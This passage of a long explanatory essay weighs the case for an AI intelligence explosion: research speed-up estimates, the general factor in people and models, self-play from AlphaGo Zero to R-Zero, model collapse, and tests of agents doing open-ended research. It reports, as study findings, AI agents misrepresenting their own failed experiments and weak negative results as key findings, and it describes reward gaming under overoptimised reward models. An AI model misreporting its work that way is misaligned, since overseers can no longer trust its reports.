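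Those remaining tasks include choosing what to work on, where AI's progress is harder to judge. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. But it does suggest that AI research may not always depend on people for good ideas.

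Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to the labour speed-up behind it. She estimates that software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.

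She then adds an effect that Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up would be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff.

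Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that this speed-up compounds from one model to the next. It also assumes that METR's central estimate is about right, that AI is the main cause of the speed-up, and that AI will keep taking over the work people still do, including choosing experiments, before any shortage slows the company down. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, which supports the last assumption, but that finding covers only the next year and rests on evidence the public can't see.

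Tadepalli's argument bears on the squaring step in the estimate, which is valid only if research compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic instead increased research compute in proportion to the labour added by AI, a two- to threefold rise in the pace of software progress would require only a two- to threefold rise in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic would then be much further from automating research than Cotra thinks, and each further step would need more chips as well as better AI. If research compute were fixed, Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally implies that another tenfold labour speed-up would make software improve only about 3.2 times as fast.

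## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

Good didn't have to settle whether intelligence is one ability or many, because he defined his ultraintelligent machine as better than any person at every intellectual activity. Most current forecasts start with a narrower AI system that outdoes people at AI research, so forecasters have to explain how it would come to excel at law, biology and every other intellectual activity.

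A common explanation is that intelligence is a single ability, so a system that becomes more intelligent gets better at everything. This idea runs together three claims:

1. Abilities correlate, so whoever does well on one test tends to do well on others.
2. A single mechanism causes the correlation.
3. Strengthening that mechanism improves every ability.

Each claim can be true without the next. Suppose that hunger causes height, strength and school marks to correlate among the children of a poor country. More food would improve all three in hungry children but do little for children who already eat well. The first two claims would then be true, but the third would be true only up to a point.

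### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that this was due to a general ability, which he called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews more than a century of research on the idea. The correlations appear in many populations and sets of tests, and g predicts job performance, education and health.

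Researchers extract g with factor analysis or a close relative, principal component analysis. They start with the correlations between every pair of tests, then look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. That sum is the first component. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, its share of the total variation is

[1 + (K−1)·r] / K

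Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give a share of 55%, which is within the 40–60% that Krakauer reports for people.

The calculation can't explain why the tests correlate. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If there were 100 of these abilities and each test used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 25 of their 50 abilities, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would give a first component that accounts for about 55% of the variance, even though none of the abilities is general and improving one would not improve the others.

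Another theory is that separate abilities help each other develop as a child grows up. Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. Supporters of the rival theories accept some form of the pattern but deny that a single capacity causes it.

Factor analysis also doesn't turn intelligence into a quantity like weight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't the same gain as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing between scores comes from the assumptions behind the scale. The method works only on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has equally or that everyone lacks. It also gives no information about minds far outside the human range.

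### The general factor in language models

AI researchers can do the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used the most models, 591. Krakauer used only the 19 models that had scores on all five of his benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) include similar analyses. So does Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses the data behind its capabilities index, the ECI.

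| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | – | – | almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | – | up to 39 | about 50% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and some of the data have large gaps, but a dominant factor appears every time. A benchmark's subject also matters surprisingly little. In Epoch AI's data on 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.79 if the benchmarks are in the same category and 0.68 if they aren't.

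Researchers disagree about whether there are further factors. In a study of 29 models, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, and notes that psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to cover most of human intelligence.

So the first of the three claims is at least as true of models as of people. The second is much less certain, because models differ in ways that people don't. One model can be a hundred times larger than another, and a company usually builds each new model to beat the last one at everything. If size explains 80% of the variation on each of ten benchmarks, and nothing else connects them, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.8 and the first component will account for 82% of the variation. Among models of the same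 size, the correlation will be zero.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared a standard factor analysis of language models' test scores with a statistical model in which a language model's size affects a set of capabilities, which then affect its scores. The second approach fitted the data better, and the dominant factor disappeared, apparently because it had reflected size.

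This result is less damaging to proponents than it may seem. If larger models are better at everything, then size is a mechanism of the kind the third claim requires, at least for models trained on a broad range of text. A software-only explosion can't add chips, but a more efficient training algorithm lets a company train a larger model on the same chips. It is still unclear whether the software improvements that companies now rely on have as broad an effect as size does.

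Krakauer found hints that AI models' scores on different tests have become less closely correlated. The first component explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies mostly competed by making models larger. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it explained 64%. But the later group had only four models, and with so few, even random scores can produce a first component of about that size.

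Epoch AI's data have a faint second component, which is high for models that are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst showed it to a colleague, who immediately recognised it as a description of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Lee reports a more recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's model scores a record 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI, but its 164 for software engineering is below the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These gaps are small on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

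Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to provide them.

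In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert gave an insider's reasons to believe in the contingent world. He wrote that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for new data almost identical to the test questions. In his experience, AI researchers usually solve a problem by working on it, rarely by accident. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers couldn't have prepared for, but outsiders can't be sure what is unusual because they don't know what the training data contained.

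### Ability and power

The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out another ambiguity in the word "intelligence." It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, which is roughly what g measures, or the power to achieve a wide range of goals. Much of that power comes from tools and institutions, such as those needed to reach the Moon.

Vinding describes two simple models of progress at opposite ends of a spectrum. In one, individual ability is by far the main limit on technology, so growth explodes once machines surpass it. In the other, individual ability is one limit among many, so technology keeps advancing at roughly its usual pace even after machines surpass it, because the other limits remain.

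He finds the model with many limits more plausible. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, so better tools and accumulated culture must account for most of what people have achieved since then. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

Neither observation is strong evidence against an explosion. If individual ability has barely changed in 20,000 years, we can't learn from history what would happen if it rose. The number of people did change, and Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of human history. AI would add a very large number of minds, although unlike people they would not automatically be able to do physical work. Slowing growth is also compatible with a later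 explosion, because people limit growth for as long as machines can do only part of the work.

Vinding's distinction matters less for AI research than for the wider economy. An AI company also depends on tools, but most of them, apart from its chips, are software that AI researchers could build themselves.

### The case for many abilities

The most visible evidence for separate abilities is the jaggedness of AI systems, which outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. For years, models could answer science questions that most people with a degree get wrong, but failed visual puzzles that almost anyone can solve. No single scale can rank people and those models correctly on both kinds of test.

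Epoch AI now measures jaggedness by giving models its employees' work and grading the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models each met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

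The results from November are harder to reconcile with a single ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's work, so the index barely captures the difference between them. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

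These tasks all come from one organisation, and uneven performance today is weak evidence that any particular gap will last. Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out.

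François Chollet, a prominent critic of the intelligence explosion, thinks such tests measure the wrong thing. In a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. If one program learns a game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by his definition. With enough training data, a developer can give a system almost any skill without making it better at learning the next one.

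By this standard, models have been poor learners, but they are improving. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 are the first to get substantially better over the ten games.

Chollet's definition doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI researchers can try to improve learning efficiency. If each generation of AI learned more efficiently than the last and used that ability to design the next, the result would be an explosion of intelligence as he defines it. His view counts against an explosion only when combined with the claim that today's methods produce skills that come from large amounts of training data, and nothing that would help with a research problem unlike any in that data.

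Eric Drexler went further in 2019 and argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent. He described it as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited job such as translating text, designing a circuit or testing software. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can learn to do almost anything even if no part of it is generally intelligent. Drexler thought a single system was unlikely to improve itself rapidly, but he expected AI to speed up its own development a great deal. A person can therefore believe that intelligence is many abilities and still expect explosive progress. Drexler's model mainly changes who ends up with the power, since there may be no single superintelligent agent.

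Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said it doesn't. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and seems general to people only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite mind has to specialise somewhat, but brains and AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about words, and that something learnable in principle can be hopelessly inefficient to learn in practice.

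Who was right has no bearing on an intelligence explosion. A system specialised in the same things as people could still do AI research, and the astronomically many unsolvable problems LeCun describes would not prevent it from doing so.

### From AI research to everything else

Proponents' argument doesn't require AI to be good at everything from the start. AI research is a fairly narrow skill, but it produces learning algorithms, which are general. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation, as Kearns notes, not to automate law or programming. The Transformer turned out to be good at learning almost anything that people write down. An AI system that knew nothing about medicine could likewise invent a training method that produced an excellent AI doctor.

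This argument leaves out the role of data. The Transformer's generality came partly from its design and partly from the internet, which already contained an enormous amount of text on nearly every subject. Many of the skills that models still lack, such as running a clinical trial or managing a difficult client, have left much less of a written record.

Even in Epoch AI's contingent world, automated researchers could make progress by working through the missing skills one at a time. Suppose that 1,000 fields each needed ten person-years of work on practice problems and grading. A million AI researchers working at human speed could finish those 10,000 person-years of work in about four days. They might therefore produce a system that is good at everything without any general ability behind it. This works only in fields where the researchers can tell good answers from bad ones without waiting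 for real-world evidence.

### The weakest skill

Skeptics reply that AI research also requires many different skills. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks it into more than 60 tasks, including choosing experiments, watching training runs for signs of trouble, and keeping large clusters of chips working. The list is modeled on a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each task on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human help. It split tasks further where it thought AI would take over the parts at very different times, so it expects automation of AI research to be uneven.

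Lambert thinks the hardest parts of AI research are the least orderly. He describes researchers exploring data, building intuitions and betting on large training runs because of a lingering feeling. While developing the model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics, which nobody had been aiming for. He expects AI to be very good at raising a clear score, but doubts that this leads to the kind of idea that made someone try to train GPT-3.

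A proponent replied under Lambert's article that the *AI 2027* forecast already allows for this. In its scenario, AI that only automates the engineering speeds up research about fivefold. The larger speed-ups come later, from systems that beat people at AI research as a whole, including the messy parts. *AI 2027* estimates that people would take about five years to get from the first kind of system to the second without AI's help. The proponent and Lambert therefore agree that engineering skill alone isn't enough, but disagree about how long the rest will take.

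How much a missing skill matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be 0.61. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, and AI can do unlimited amounts of the rest, his model limits the speed-up of research to

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so the claim that the weakest skill sets the pace is literally true.

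| Share of tasks that only people can do | Largest speed-up if σ = 0 | Largest speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |
| None | no limit | no limit |

(These figures ignore the need for chips to run experiments.)

Even on the most pessimistic assumption, a missing skill would limit the speed-up, not prevent it. If people still had to do 1% of the tasks, research labour could become 100 times as productive. But any limit stops progress from accelerating itself indefinitely, so the skeptic's argument succeeds if AI remains unable to learn some essential skill while mastering the rest. If AI took over nearly all of the engineering but still couldn't choose good experiments several years later, proponents should conclude that the feedback loop is much weaker than they thought. If AI learned to choose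 them soon after mastering the engineering, the view that intelligence is a bundle of skills would no longer be a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

Factor analysis can't help settle this, because an ability that every model lacks produces no differences between models. Epoch AI acknowledges that lists of tasks have a weakness too, because AI might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. A million copies of the same model may not need every skill that is essential to a team of people. For example, they may never need to write a memo summarising their results if they can share what they know in other ways.

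The other crux is whether automated researchers could build AI that excels in other fields without new data from those fields, and it depends more on how general the gains are. An algorithm that learns medicine from a hundredth of the usual number of cases still needs those cases, and there may be none to learn from for a disease that nobody has treated successfully.

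## What self-play shows about learning without outside data

In a few fields, AI can generate its own examples to learn from. A program that knows the rules of Go can play against itself and learn from which side wins, without ever seeing a game between people. This method is called self-play, and its success in 2017 suggested that AI might be able to surpass human knowledge.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

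In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that began with random moves and used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of who will win, v. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations, using p to decide which moves to explore and v to evaluate the resulting positions. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules then determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.

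Apart from a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − π·log p

The first term shrinks as the network predicts the winner more accurately. The second shrinks as the network's initial move choices get closer to the moves the search selects. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The result of each game also corrects the network's evaluations of positions, which the search relies on.

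After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program of similar design that had learned partly from human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

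Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a more general version applied to three games. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips generating games. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so each copy could play only one.

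### What the result meant for fast progress

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a sudden intelligence explosion. Hanson expected AI to need many components, developed by many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But one laboratory had built a fairly simple program that used none of the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, and it played better as a result. Yudkowsky thought this supported his earlier remark that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap".

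Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be. He thought it better to look at the strongest and broadest systems that exist, such as the human brain. He had a good point, because Go is unusual. A program can rediscover what Go experts know from the rules alone, but medicine, for example, has no similar set of rules that would make this possible.

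Yudkowsky noted that the training resembled Paul Christiano's proposed "capability amplification", in which a system gets extra time or help to produce a better answer and then learns to produce that answer directly. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in progress, while Christiano has long expected progress to be fast but fairly continuous. When the two argued about this in late 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He thought that if the reports were true, they were "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Two weeks earlier, he had pointed out a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour.

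A sudden jump can come from a good idea that people had, so it is not evidence of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky wrote that his original argument was mostly about self-improvement, and AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself.

### What makes a domain closed

Go is a closed domain, meaning a system can learn it without new information from outside. The rules are known, so a program can calculate exactly what follows from any move. The final score is a perfect verifier, or check on whether an answer is right. Trials also take little time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, which would have taken about 560 years if played one after another at an hour each.

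Two-player games also let a system learn from the first game onwards, because one player wins even when both move at random. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty.

Most problems don't work like this. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a hundred attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. With a one-in-a-million chance, all hundred attempts will almost certainly fail, and the system gets no hint about how to improve. A network that produced random text would learn nothing from trying to prove theorems.

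### From games to checkable problems

Language models get past this obstacle by training first on text that people wrote. They can then learn from problems with checkable answers. In an early method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. Generating many attempts corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's search, and the answer key to the game's final score.

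*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by software tests, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that systems tend to improve more when they use more reliable signals, though they did not measure this. The self-improving systems listed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) show a similar dependence on checkable answers, with 31 of the 45 learning from a target that a machine can check.

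Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without a check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get them adding new information again.

Whether this kind of training can produce broadly capable AI depends on two questions Toner poses in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The first is where, beyond mathematics and coding, machines can grade answers to hard problems, and the second is how much training on those problems improves performance elsewhere. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was pessimistic about the second. Companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in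 Excel, and he argued that this made little sense if AI was about to learn new jobs as people do.

### Systems that set their own problems

People usually choose the problems a model practices on, but models can also generate them. R-Zero uses two copies of one pretrained model. One, the Challenger, earns a reward for posing problems that the other, the Solver, can solve only some of the time. The Solver earns a reward for solving them. Problems that the Solver always or never solves are useless for training because every attempt earns the same reward. Absolute Zero also generates its own problems, and Agent0 extends the idea to tasks that require tools.

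Self-play systems differ in where they get the correct answers. Absolute Zero poses problems about short programs and runs the programs to get the answers. R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, so if the Solver usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces it.

Chen and colleagues report that self-play works very well for language models when a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. But Challengers, the models that pose the problems, tend to settle on a narrow range that earns the reward, which leaves the Solver with little new to learn. The survey also describes research that found that collapse is the default outcome if either the filtering of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

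A reliable check doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. In one study of models learning to code, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within a training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was a verifiable pass or fail. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, improved smoothly throughout. One likely reason is that a Go program has to beat an opponent exactly as good as itself to earn its reward, so it can't succeed by finding convenient problems.

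### Mathematics in 2026

Outside games, mathematics comes closest to a closed domain. Software can check whether a proof written in a formal language is valid, and each attempt requires only computing power.

AI has improved at mathematics very fast. As Patel recounts, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's AI then took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

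Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger by learning without human knowledge, these systems depended on it. Patel credits the mathematical results largely to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and the models first had to learn those ideas from human writing. Mathematicians also chose the problems. Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

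| | Starting point | Who sets the problems | What checks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random network | The program, by playing itself | Final score |
| STaR | Model trained on human text | People | Answer key |
| Absolute Zero | Model trained on human text | The model | Running the program |
| R-Zero | Model trained on human text | The model | Its own most common answer |
| Mathematics in 2026 | Model trained on human text | Mostly mathematicians | Rules of proof |

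### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output without any check can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output first lose rare cases and eventually degenerate, a process called model collapse.

Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a thousand words, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears. A second model trained only on text missing the word would never learn it, and neither would any later model in the chain. Real training sets are much larger, but they contain many facts and expressions rare enough to disappear in this way.

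Keeping the original text in the training set prevents the loss of rare words, because every new model is trained on them again. Filtering the model's output with a good verifier also helps, because the filter adds information the model didn't have. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games, but the rules of Go determined who won each one.

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Hector Zenil that models degenerate if the share of outside information in their training shrinks towards zero. Other researchers treat collapse as an engineering problem and have found ways to avoid it in particular systems. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, but that developers don't have to build such loops. Researchers don't know how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

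Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to an intelligence explosion driven by work whose results can be checked, but a better one if AI researchers have to rely on their own opinions about which research is good.

### Is AI research a closed domain?

Some parts of AI research already meet the conditions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Chen and colleagues report that it sped up matrix multiplication, improved scheduling in Google's data centres and simplified circuits in its AI chips. A machine could measure each of these improvements.

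By November 2026, Patel had come to think that much of the rest is checkable too. He argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas AI companies care whether a method makes their models better, even if nobody knows why. Trying huge numbers of ideas could therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

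Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a score before AI can improve it. The score must capture what people want and be hard to cheat, and building one takes data and practice environments. She called this "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and thought Patel had avoided the problem by saying that AI would automate the data.

Patel replied that good measures already exist. For years, the first stage of training has been guided by a model's held-out loss, which is its error in predicting text it did not train on. Researchers could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that reasoning models were first applied to school mathematics and simple coding but, as happened with the Transformer, turned out to be useful far beyond their first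 tasks.

Patel argued that most improvements in data come from machine-learning researchers, who need no expertise in the subjects the data cover. He based this on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study in which he and others trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale tested, the newest data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the newest design. The two gains overlap. The study's yearly figure for both changes combined implies a reduction of about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

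Much of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could make this kind of progress simply by testing different data, which supports Patel. However, most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. The study did not test synthetic data, which might get around that limit. It also used very small models, which probably benefit more from careful filtering than large ones.

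The study also provides some of the best evidence for Wu's objection. Because the training data varied, Dwarkesh Podcast could not compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, so it used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary web prose. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The study suggests this was because the specialised text did little to help with the benchmark questions. An automated researcher that relied on these benchmarks might have discarded the science and the code.

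Optimising a flawed measure also makes its flaws matter more. Chen and colleagues cite research by Leo Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are AI models that score the output of other models. Gao's team found that as training pushes the score higher, the true quality of the output rises for a while and then falls. Patel's test of unfamiliar video games would be harder to cheat, but only while someone kept supplying games unlike those the AI had practised on.

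Wu is right that AI research lacks a perfect verifier. But Patel may still be right that imperfect ones are good enough for a great deal of progress, since human researchers have relied on them for years. Even then, testing an idea on a large model would take far more compute than a trial in Go.

### Giving agents an open question

Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with a clear score, so they can't show how AI handles the rest of a researcher's job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, because they were not yet public.

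Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One covered controlling the personas of language models, and the other covered detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate funds for chips.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Both authors thought the agents had reviewed the literature well and started from sensible hypotheses, like the ones they had first come up with themselves. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as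 important findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers as verifiers to train better researchers. But with only two papers, both bad, they could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. Chen and colleagues describe a larger test in which twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals and consistently overestimated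 their soundness.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with an OpenAI model and got similar failures, but companies have released stronger models since then. The rejections were not a great surprise, because before the experiment twelve of the researchers involved had given an agent a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance.

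It is also unclear how much these failures matter for an intelligence explosion. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, agents could greatly speed up AI progress while still writing bad papers. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", and that good ideas will become more valuable as a result.

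Developers can make some research checkable by drawing on existing work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained on 310 tasks based on 100 published papers. In each task, the model tries to reproduce a hidden result, and an AI judge grades the attempt. Using a coding agent as a tool, Faraday beat larger standard models on 73% of machine-learning tasks of the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from a field held back from training. Its training tasks still came from the work of human researchers, who had decided which questions were worth asking.

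*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested what happens when AI agents choose the research question themselves. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main finding partly predictable from the study's design. If AI reviewers tend to be generous, the papers' real novelty may be even lower.

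### What the designers contributed

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can surpass the best people at a difficult task without copying them, but not that a system can improve the way it learns. The program got better at Go for 40 days, while its learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers had designed, stayed the same.

Silver and colleagues trained older and newer network designs on the same games and found that the design mattered a great deal. A newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. A player rated 1,200 points below an opponent can expect to win roughly one game in a thousand.

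An automated researcher could have made those comparisons, because the results of games show which design is better. It might also have discovered that the program didn't need human games, but only if it kept training past the early stage, when the network that imitated experts was the stronger player. An agent that gave up on ideas as quickly as the ones in the shadow evaluations might have abandoned self-play before the end of the first day.

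## How far progress waits on the physical world

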